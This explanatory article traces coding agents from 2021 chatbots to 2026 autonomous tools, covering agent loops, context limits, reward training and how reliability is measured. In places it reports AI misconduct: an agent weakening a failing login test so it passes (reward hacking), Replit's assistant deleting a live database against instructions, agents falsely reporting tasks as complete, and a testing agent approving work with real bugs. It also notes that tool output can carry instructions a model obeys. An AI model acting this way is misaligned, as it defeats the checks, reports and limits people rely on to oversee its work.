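# From Chatbots to Autonomous Coding Agents, and How Their Reliability Is Measured

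## Language models, agents and reliability: the basic ideas

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, change and run software on a person's behalf. In 2021 the language models available to programmers could finish a line of code or answer a question about one. By 2026 many programmers were giving them whole tasks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of respondents to the 2025 Stack Overflow developer survey used AI agents, as did 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. The tasks have also grown. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026 about 70% of individual users of Codex, the company's coding agent, had requested at least one piece of work that would take a person more than an hour. This estimate is rough because a language model made it from a small sample of transcripts.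 As agents do more of the work, people read less of it, so the agents' reliability matters more.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program trained to continue text. After "the cat sat on the" it will almost certainly supply "mat" (an example from Willison's *How coding agents work*). It will also complete a Python function for downloading a file when given the first line. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token. The software running the model picks one and adds it to the text, and the model then repeats the computation on the longer text.

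The software normally picks the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it usually picks the most likely token, but not always. A different choice early on changes the text that all later tokens depend on. An operator can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software pick the most likely token every time.

Even at temperature zero, two identical requests can produce different answers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because of how busy the server was. Computers round numbers as they add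 them, so the order of a long addition slightly affects the total, and the server changes that order depending on how many other requests it is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. When the company rewrote the arithmetic so that the order no longer depended on load, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly. The company says nearly all commercial services still vary in this way. The effect is larger in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces differences in these models' reasoning and accuracy back to rounding in the first few tokens.

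A chatbot is a language model used in conversation, where each reply goes to a person who decides what to do with it. The model produces each reply by continuing text. The chat software keeps a transcript with the user's and assistant's parts labelled, and sends it to the model with the assistant's next part left blank. The model fills in the blank, and the software displays the result. The model retains nothing between turns, so the software sends the whole conversation each time. With a plain chatbot, nothing outside the chat window changes unless the person changes it.

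### Agents, harnesses and autonomy

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools in a loop. It acts, receives the result and acts again. A tool might search a folder, edit a file or run a command. The model can only produce text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the commands it writes and adds the results to the text the model reads next. Willison points out in *What is agentic engineering?* that the indispensable tool for a coding agent is the one that runs code, because without it the model cannot find out whether its code works.

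People argued about the word "agent" for years. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, collected 211 definitions from readers before settling on tools in a loop. Outside engineering, the word often means a substitute for an employee, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) still found no agreed definition. For measurement, it matters more whether "agent" includes the model. The developer Michael Lynch uses the word for the harness alone. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* (2026), he compares the model to a brain and the agent to a body, and complains that the bodies have lagged behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent" for the model and harness together. That sense is better for discussing success and failure, because a good model in a poor harness can fail at work it could otherwise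 do.

Autonomy is how much an agent does, and with what consequences, before a person checks it. Engineers were grading autonomy long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role. An operator directs everything. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant offers preferences and expertise while the agent leads. An approver steps in only at risky or blocked points, and an observer can do little more than watch.

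Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from how good the agent is. A very able agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run alone on a narrow job. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn that off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. The autonomy people grant seems to depend more on the person than on the job. In a survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they reported granting, and differences between kinds of work for about 2%.

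### One request at four degrees of autonomy

Suppose a web application has a test that tries to log in with an empty password and expects a refusal. The test fails because the application lets the user in. A developer asks, "fix this failing login test". The right fix is to make the login code reject empty passwords. A wrong fix is to change the test so that it expects the login to work. The test would then pass, but anyone could still log in without a password.

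With a chatbot, the developer pastes the test and the error message into the chat window, reads the reply and copies the proposed code back into the project. Lynch worked this way until early 2025. If the reply proposes changing the test, the developer can see that before copying anything into the project. They have to catch it then, because the tests would pass after the change, whereas many other mistakes would show up when they ran the tests a few minutes later.

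An editor that suggests code works in smaller pieces. As the developer types, the model proposes the next few lines, which the developer accepts with a keystroke or ignores by typing on. The developer may notice a bad suggestion within seconds or let it through, but either way has chosen the file and is looking at the line. Most researchers would not call this an agent, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) excluded tools that only complete code.

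A supervised agent takes the request, searches the project, runs the test, reads the error and prepares an edit. The harness then pauses for the developer's approval before applying the edit. The developer can catch the altered test when asked for approval, while watching the agent work, or afterwards in the list of changed lines.

Developers do not always use those chances. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 64% said that they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. That second share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures are self-reported, and the true ones may be worse. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025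 rarely monitored an agent in real time. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which would lead them to accept faulty code in the example of the altered login test.

A developer gives an agent the request in the evening, perhaps along with a dozen others, and goes home. The agent, working unattended, edits the test, runs the whole suite, sees it pass and submits the change. Nobody could notice the problem until someone reviews the change the next day, if anybody does. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests (changes submitted for a project to accept) that developers had written with AI for open-source projects. It found that when the contributor had no earlier ownership of the code, projects merged about 80% of these requests without any explicit review. Once the change is merged, the problem stays hidden until a colleague happens to read the test months later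 or a stranger leaves the password field blank.

Some failures of unattended agents only waste time. Lynch once started a long task before bed and found in the morning that the agent had stopped after two minutes to ask what to name a branch, then waited all night for an answer.

The same model could power all four versions and make the same mistake in each. With less supervision, a person can take much longer to find the mistake, and by then other people may have built on it.

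### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, while reliability is how dependably it does it. A reliable system performs consistently, keeps working when conditions change, and has failures that are predictable and do limited harm. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Because an agent's behaviour varies, evidence about its reliability has to come from many runs.

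Suppose two agents repeatedly attempt the same ten routine jobs, including the login repair, and both succeed 80% of the time. The first completes the same eight jobs on every run and always fails at the other two, say one that changes the database and one that involves time zones. The second can do all ten, but it fails at each one about one time in five, with no pattern.

Suppose two agents each complete eight out of ten jobs on average. The first always fails the same two jobs, while the second can fail any of the ten on a given run. After a few weeks with the first agent, a developer knows which two jobs to keep and can hand over the other eight with some confidence. The second agent has no such pattern to learn. It may repair a login test one day and fail at the same repair the next, so somebody has to check every result. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards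 a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, an average success rate cannot distinguish these two agents, even though the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to leave unattended.

By the definition above, the second agent is the more capable of the two, because it completes every job at least some of the time. If the developer has a quick and trustworthy way to recognise a good result, running this agent again will usually repair a failure, whereas rerunning the first agent does not help with the two jobs it always fails. The unpredictable agent is therefore hard to use unless something dependable checks its output.

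Reliability involves more than consistency. The blog post *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, starts from what people mean by a reliable coworker, which is someone who gets the same thing right every time, copes when conditions are imperfect, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix. The first imaginary agent might meet only the first of these standards. It might fail one of the eight jobs it usually does well if the request were slightly reworded. It might report success on an eleventh job regardless of the outcome. And one of its two predictable failures might be as serious as one the post cites, in which an AI assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

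Developers and researchers mostly compare agents using benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, a grader that determines whether each run succeeded, and a rule for turning those results into a score. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, takes real problem reports from Python projects. Its grader runs the project's tests and accepts a solution only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass.

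A grader of this kind ignores what the agent reports about its own work, because the report can be wrong. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent can report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that reported a task as complete with parts missing or broken. But Rabanser and colleagues note that the usual benchmark result is one number from one run of each task in an unchanging environment. By that measure, both imaginary agents would score about 80% on the ten jobs.

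An agent's unpredictable failures hardly matter while a person reads everything it produces. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but, as Rabanser and colleagues argue, still be unacceptable running on its own. However, people can't read code as fast as agents can write it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users at OpenAI were generating more than 60 hours of agent work per person per day, spread over many agents running at once.

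Once nobody reads each step, the developer can no longer catch the altered login test by judging the code. The developer must instead rely on measurements, available before the agent starts, of how often this model in this harness succeeds at this kind of job, how much its results vary from run to run, and how bad the failures are.

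## How a language model becomes an agent that can work on code

The harness connects a language model to its tools through a short loop. The loop's basic design has changed little since 2021, but the tools, the handling of long histories and the training of the models have changed a great deal.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a note on permissions and the working folder, and the user's request. The list gives each tool's name, a short description and the values the tool accepts. The Codex shell tool, for example, needs a command and optionally takes a folder and a time limit.

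The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and the values to give it. In Bolin's example, the model calls the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends everything back to the model. In pseudocode:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, user request]
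repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    append reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        output = run(tool call)
        append output to history
```

The harness resends the whole history with every request. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request carries 100,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together carry about five million. Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by caching, which reuses work already done on the start of a prompt. This works only if the start is identical, so Codex adds to the end of the history and avoids editing earlier parts. For example, if the user switches folders, the harness appends a message about the new folder. Bolin recalls an early bug in which the harness listed some tools in a varying order, which prevented the cached work from being reused.

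The invented run below applies the loop to the login bug from the opening example. It follows the order of work that *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports for an early coding agent.

1. The model searches the project for "empty password". The harness returns one match, in `tests/test_login.py`.
2. The model opens that file. The test submits an empty password and expects a refusal.
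3. The model runs the test. The output is "expected 401, got 200", which means that the application accepted a login it should have refused.
4. The model searches for the login code and opens `auth/login.py`. One line amounts to "if there is a password and it is wrong, refuse", so an empty password skips the check.
5. The model rewrites the line as "if the password is missing or wrong, refuse", but leaves out a bracket. The harness checks the syntax, discards the edit and returns an error.
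6. The model sends the edit again with the bracket in place, and the harness applies it.
7. The model runs the login test, which passes.
8. The model runs the project's whole test suite, which also passes.
9. The model writes a summary of the change. The summary contains no tool call, so the harness stops.

If the model had changed the test instead of the login code, the later steps would have looked the same, because this harness checks only the syntax of an edit.

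In the runs that Yang and colleagues studied, the agent always began by writing a script to reproduce the bug or searching for its source. From about the fifth step, it mostly alternated between editing and running code. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps.

### Where the parts came from

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described an early version of the loop, built at OpenAI to answer questions using the web. The model, a version of GPT-3, received a written summary of the current page and replied with one of a fixed set of commands, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. Browser software carried out the command and wrote a new summary. Each step started with a fresh prompt, so the model had no memory of earlier steps beyond what the summary recorded. GPT-3 could not produce commands in the right format at first, so the researchers trained it on about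 6,000 examples of people using the same browser.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) got a model to use tools, mostly without extra training, by putting one to six worked examples in the prompt. Each example is made up of thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text in which the model plans or reviews its progress. It changes nothing outside the prompt, but the model can use it in later steps.

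The benefit of combining thoughts and actions, as ReAct does, depended on the task. On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model scored 27.4% with ReAct, 25.7% with actions alone, and 29.4% when it reasoned without looking anything up. On a set of claims to verify, ReAct did best, at 60.9%. The researchers also read 50 wrong answers to the Wikipedia questions from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, but none with ReAct. ReAct's failures included faulty reasoning (47%), which sometimes meant repeating the same step, and searches that returned nothing useful (23%).

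*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that ReAct's gains come from alternating thoughts with actions. In its experiments with a text-based household game, the alternation contributed little, and success depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Even swapping words in the examples for synonyms could affect the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique, but it applies less to later agents, because developers trained tool use into the models and so relied less on examples in the prompt.

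*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed how to teach a model to use tools with very little human labelling. The researchers had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, then ran the calls. They kept a call only if seeing it with its result reduced the model's error in predicting the following text by at least a set threshold, compared both with seeing no call and with seeing the call without its result. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", for example, a calculator call dividing 400 by 1,400 makes "29%" much easier to predict.

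They then trained the model on the text with the surviving calls included. When the trained model wrote a call, software paused the model, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. On three sets of fact-completion questions, the trained model beat the best comparison model of the same size by 5 to 19 percentage points. The researchers allowed at most one call per question in these tests, so the model could not use one result to choose its next call.

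Tool calling became a standard product feature in June 2023. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that developers could describe their own functions to a model trained to recognise when to call one and to write the call in the right format. Asked about the weather in Boston, the model could produce a call to `get_current_weather` with "Boston" as the location. The developer's program then ran the function and returned the result. Willison described this at the time as effectively an implementation of ReAct. OpenAI also warned that text returned by a tool could contain instructions that the model would follow, and advised developers to ask users to confirm consequential actions.

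Yang and colleagues then studied how much the design of the tools mattered for coding. Their system, SWE-agent, gave the model commands built for it: a search that returned a short list of matches, a viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. They tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug fixes from real Python projects. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% when it received some relevant files and had to write the fix in a single attempt. It solved 11.0% when it worked in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18.0% when it worked in a loop with SWE-agent's tools. Both loops cost over ten times as much per solved task as the single attempt.

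The researchers also removed or changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| No special editing command | 10.3% |
| Editing without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special search command | 15.7% |
| Viewer showing 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer showing the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier tool output kept in the prompt | 15.0% |
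| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

With only 300 tasks, the smallest differences could be chance. Without the worked example, for instance, the agent solved five fewer tasks. The larger drops are more convincing, and some are surprising. Showing search results one at a time worked worse than having no special search command, because the agent tended to step through every match until it ran out of money or room in its prompt. These results come from a 2024 model, and newer ones may need less help. In Bolin's 2026 example, the model reads a file with an ordinary shell command.

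Developers still had to connect each agent to each outside service, such as a database or an issue tracker. Ten applications and twenty services could require 200 connectors. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, published in November 2024, proposed a common standard, usually called MCP. A service offers its data and tools through an MCP server, and any application that follows the standard can use them. The same applications and services then need 30 pieces of software, one for each.

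Use of the protocol grew quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with it, four times as many as at the start of the year. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) says MCP tool calls through OpenAI reached 98 times their January level by August. The foundation now looks after the standard, so it has an interest in reporting growth, and download counts are a poor guide to how many people use the kits. Each new connection also extends what an agent can affect. Codex's limits on file and network access cover its own shell tool but not MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

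### Limited context

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request, counting both the prompt and the reply. An agent that reads large files can fill it quickly.

*Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes a run at Anthropic in which an agent had to compare eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each. The prompt held 1,058 tokens at the first request and 166,043 at the second, after the agent had read four documents. By the fifth and last request, it held 335,279 tokens, 96% of them from the documents. The run finished because the model had a context window of one million tokens. A model with a 200,000-token window would have stopped after the third request. Even when everything fits, models tend to recall details less accurately as the window fills, an effect known as context rot.

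One remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the harness replaces it with the summary. He repeated the task with compaction set to begin at 180,000 tokens. A summary of 2,783 tokens replaced the earlier history, and the agent finished with fewer than 6,000 tokens in its prompt. When he searched the summary, he found all three central facts he was looking for, but none of the three obscure figures from the documents' appendices.

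This was a small and crude test. He chose figures that a summary would probably omit, and he checked for a worm's lifespan by searching only for the characters "18", which could have appeared for other reasons. Still, the result illustrates a difficulty for coding agents. A developer may mention early on that an old version of an app depends on some odd behaviour. If the summary omits that remark, the agent may later treat the behaviour as a bug, change it and break the app. The developer may also be unable to check what the summary kept. Codex's current method, for example, includes an encrypted item that carries forward the model's understanding of the conversation but that people cannot read.

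A harness can also delete old tool output while keeping a record of each call. In He's demonstration, deleting two of three documents cut the history from about 129,000 tokens to 43,000. SWE-agent similarly shortened all but the last five outputs, and it solved fewer tasks when it kept every output in full. Deletion takes little compute because no model has to write a summary, and an agent that needs a file again can reopen it. Some output is harder to recover. For example, rerunning a test will not show how the old code behaved if the agent has since changed it.

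Agents can also write notes to files outside the context window and read them later, even in a new session. These notes might list the finished parts of a project, the commands for running its tests and the approaches that failed. They contain only what the agent chose to record, and they can go out of date. ericfode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's work, describes agents that started a new session, saw that some progress had been made and wrongly declared the whole project finished.

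For large jobs, an agent can pass part of the work to a subagent, a second agent with its own empty context window. For example, the subagent might search for every place where a program checks passwords. According to The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens on such a task and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. This keeps the main agent's prompt short, but the main agent never receives the evidence behind the summary. If the subagent missed a file, the main agent is unlikely to detect the omission.

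Subagents can also work at the same time, though agents do not always run them that way. Lynch complained in October 2026 that the coding agent OpenCode had split a feature into ten subtasks, then done them one after another. Claude Code would start one or two subagents but wait for them to finish before doing anything else.

Nobody can be sure which details an agent will need later, so it is safer to keep a complete record. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores every event in a log outside the context window. After a summary has replaced earlier events in the prompt, the harness can still retrieve them from the log. The agent can therefore recover lost details, provided that something prompts it to look.

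### Training on work that a program can check

A good harness cannot make a weak model choose the right fix. Much of the improvement in coding agents came from training the models, particularly from changing what the training rewards.

WebGPT shows the older approach. After training the model to imitate people, Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons in which a person saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one. They used most of these to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

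P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A lead of one point therefore means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The researchers used the scores for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. They also had the model write 64 answers and kept the one with the highest score. People preferred the reinforcement-learned model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, and preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time.

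Preference ratings are slow to collect, and they measure what people like. A rater can easily prefer a convincing but wrong explanation of a bug to a correct one, especially if checking the code would take an hour.

When a task has a known answer, a program can check whether a model's run ended correctly. In an early example, *ReAct* trained smaller models to imitate 3,000 runs that had ended in the correct answer. A model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) then outperformed one with 62 billion that had only received examples in its prompt.

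In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model also learns from its failures. Suppose a company trains a model on the login bug. The company takes a copy of the project from before the repair and sets it up so that the tests can run. The model then attempts the task eight times, starting from the same copy each time.

After each attempt, the grader puts the original tests back, in case the model changed them, and runs the suite. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if the login test now passes and the other tests still pass, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three attempts succeed. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. In a simple version of the method, each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average:

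- for a success, 1 − 0.375 = 0.625
- for a failure, 0 − 0.375 = −0.375

The training program then changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that increases

A₁ log p₁ + A₂ log p₂ + … + A₈ log p₈,

where A is an attempt's advantage and p is the probability that the model assigned to everything it wrote in that attempt. What the model wrote in the successful attempts becomes a little more likely, and what it wrote in the failures a little less. The company repeats this with other bugs and other projects.

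Nobody has to demonstrate the repair or identify which step mattered. The method reinforces a pointless search in a successful attempt as much as the crucial edit, but over many attempts, useful steps should appear in successes more often than pointless ones do. If a task is so easy that all eight attempts succeed, or so hard that all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. The model also learns whatever the grader rewards. If the grader had not restored the original tests, an attempt could have earned full marks by weakening the login test, which is an example of reward hacking.

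Software suits this kind of training unusually well. Many projects already have tests, and their public histories contain thousands of bugs and their fixes. Researchers automatically collected the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench benchmark from 12 Python projects, and a similar process can produce training tasks. A computer can then grade the attempts continuously.

Visual design, by contrast, has no test suite. A March 2026 engineering post by Anthropic describes an attempt to have one agent design web pages and another judge them. Its author first had to write criteria for qualities such as originality, then adjust the judge with scored examples until its judgments matched the author's. This can work, but it takes much more effort than running a test, and the result still reflects one person's taste.

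The timing of recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. The three are all weighted towards programming and mathematics. The acceleration began around the time reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, arrived in 2024. These models started at a higher level than earlier ones and then improved roughly two to three times as fast.

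The report cannot show that reinforcement learning was the cause, because companies were also giving models more computing time to answer, and the two changes arrived within months of each other. It also had no measure of work that is hard to grade, so it could not show that such work improved more slowly. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, even though a program grades those too. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained for those conditions. There was also only about a year of earlier data to compare with. If Epoch AI's suggestion is right, an easily checked task is not enough for faster progress, and companies also have to train on something like it.

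### Where the loop breaks

An agent can misread the result of a tool call. In the login example, it might see the test fail and conclude that the test was wrong. The harness can also reject an agent's edits, which happened at least once in more than half of SWE-agent's runs with GPT-4 Turbo. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. Yang and colleagues used a model to sort 248 failed runs by cause. It attributed 23.4% of them to series of failed edits and about half to fixes that were wrong or too narrow. The model's labels matched the researchers' own in 87% of the cases they checked, so these shares are approximate.

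Many commands print nothing when they succeed, which can also mislead an agent, so SWE-agent's harness added a message saying that the command had worked and produced no output. But better messages cannot fix bad judgement. In Anthropic's experiments with agents that tested other agents' work, the testing agent sometimes found a real bug, convinced itself that the bug wasn't serious, and approved the work.

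Lost context causes errors that are harder to trace, because each step can look reasonable given what remains in the prompt. An agent that no longer has the developer's warning about the old app will see only odd code and tidy it up. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, agents still tended to go off course as their context window filled.

Finally, an agent can stop too early. The harness ends the loop when a reply contains no tool call, whether the agent has finished the job, given up or paused to ask a question. This is why Lynch's agent spent a night waiting for the name of a branch. Some models also hurried to finish when they seemed to be running out of context. Anthropic saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and dealt with it by starting a fresh agent with written notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the restarts only added overhead.

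An agent may also stop because the work looks complete. Anthropic's March 2026 post describes a single agent that was asked to build a program for making simple video games. The editing screens looked plausible, but the game's characters did not respond to the controls. A larger system, with one agent to plan and another to test the running program, produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. This single comparison on one request is little evidence of how often the extra expense is worthwhile.

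Some developers use scripts that send an agent back to work after it stops. This helps if the agent stopped with useful work left to do, but an agent taking the wrong approach may just pursue it for longer. SWE-agent's successful runs usually ended early, and 93% finished before using up their $4 budget, compared with 69% of all runs. Yang and colleagues suspected that a larger budget would have solved few additional tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, and many can now make use of much longer runs, but the absence of a tool call still doesn't show whether the agent should have continued.

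## How coding tools moved from suggestions to delegated work

Between 2021 and 2026, each new kind of coding product changed which part of the job programmers did themselves. In 2021, they accepted or rejected a few lines of code at a time. By early 2026, a few programmers were giving hundreds of agents a goal and letting them run for a week.

### From accepting lines to directing agents

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and opened it to all developers a year later. Copilot suggested lines of code in the editor, but the programmer still decided what to write next and ran the result. The suggestions came from Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code. OpenAI reused the name Codex in 2025 for its coding agent.

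ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could respond to a whole problem at once, but the programmer had to copy code and error messages between the chat window and the project by hand. A harness now passes them between the model and the project automatically.

Auto-GPT was designed to work toward a goal without a person prompting each step. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards published it at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user gave the program a goal, and GPT-4 divided it into steps, searched the web, wrote files and prompted itself to continue. By default, the program required the user's approval before each action, but users could turn this off with a continuous mode.

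Auto-GPT became famous within weeks, but people who tried it often found that it repeated the same step or lost track of its plan. The standard GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, which an agent adding 1,000 tokens per step would fill in eight steps. OpenAI had not yet released models trained to call tools in a set format. Many users also chose goals such as making money online, where the program could not quickly check whether it was succeeding. A better harness would have brought only a limited improvement, since even SWE-agent, a year later and with a newer GPT-4, failed to fix most of the bugs it was given.

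In March 2024, the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which took a software task, worked on it in its own cloud computer and returned a change for a person to review. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a profile of Cognition, the company was founded on the bet that agents should run for hours at a time, but in its first year the models were not good enough for that.

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI followed with a command-line version of Codex in April and a cloud version in May. With these tools, the programmer described a task, then approved the agent's actions one by one or reviewed the finished change. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini compares this stage to programming with a partner and notes that such products were still designed for a model that would run for seconds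 or minutes and then wait for a person to reply.

Some products can now start work without a request. Devin, for example, can monitor a team's messages and begin working on a problem unprompted. Silas Alberti of Cognition predicts that within a year or two, 90% of agent sessions will start with the agent finding a problem. Cognition sells Devin and Anthropic supplies models for it, so both companies have reasons to be optimistic. People would then mostly decide which fixes to accept, which can take longer than writing the code. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

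### How much work people delegate

OpenAI's June 2026 study also estimated that, by May 2026, 80.6% of individual users had asked Codex to do at least one task that would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 25.6% had requested one that would take more than eight hours. The same caution applies to these model-made estimates, which cover a random 0.1% of users. Someone who made one request for more than eight hours of work and 200 for two-minute tasks is counted in the 25.6%. The estimates also don't show whether Codex finished the work.

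The study also followed OpenAI's staff. Until August 2025, the average employee generated less than 10% of their output tokens with Codex. By June 2026, that share was above 85%, and Codex accounted for 99.8% of all output tokens staff generated in a week. The share of the total is higher than the average employee's share because heavy Codex users generate far more tokens than other staff. Token shares exaggerate how much of people's work has moved to agents, because an agent writes at every step and one delegated task can produce more tokens than dozens of questions to a chatbot.

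Growth among non-developers is also hard to interpret, because a large multiple may mostly reflect a small starting number. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers rose 137-fold among individual users but only 12-fold inside OpenAI, probably because many of its staff had started earlier.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch, or turn, lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over the months studied. The longest turns grew much more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It has since fallen somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

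Anthropic argues that the rise in turn length was too smooth to come from better models alone, since new models arrive at intervals and would have caused jumps. Users may also have become more trusting or more ambitious, and the product was improving. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn. The study also covers only interactive sessions, so it would miss people who use a script to keep restarting the agent.

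Experienced users let Claude Code run without approval in about twice the share of sessions that new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer approving every action and instead watching for trouble. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

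People often interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of these interruptions, and in 32% the person was supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. These figures don't measure how many mistakes people failed to notice.

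Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Some of these pauses may have been unnecessary, and Claude may also have failed to pause when it should have.

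Anthropic also studied nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude made these judgments. When Anthropic checked some by hand, it found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of human involvement are probably lower. However, a customer might review the agent's work later, where Anthropic could not see it.

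Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That figure doesn't measure how closely they checked the code.

The best-known statistics are about Anthropic's own code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that the share had reached 90% by the company's stock-market filing in October. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) explains that a widely shared post misreported the earlier figure as the share of Anthropic's engineers who had moved to agents.

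The share of code written by agents can rise even when programmers write as much as before. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900, the agent's share is 90%. The share doesn't show who decided what to build or how many of the lines a person read.

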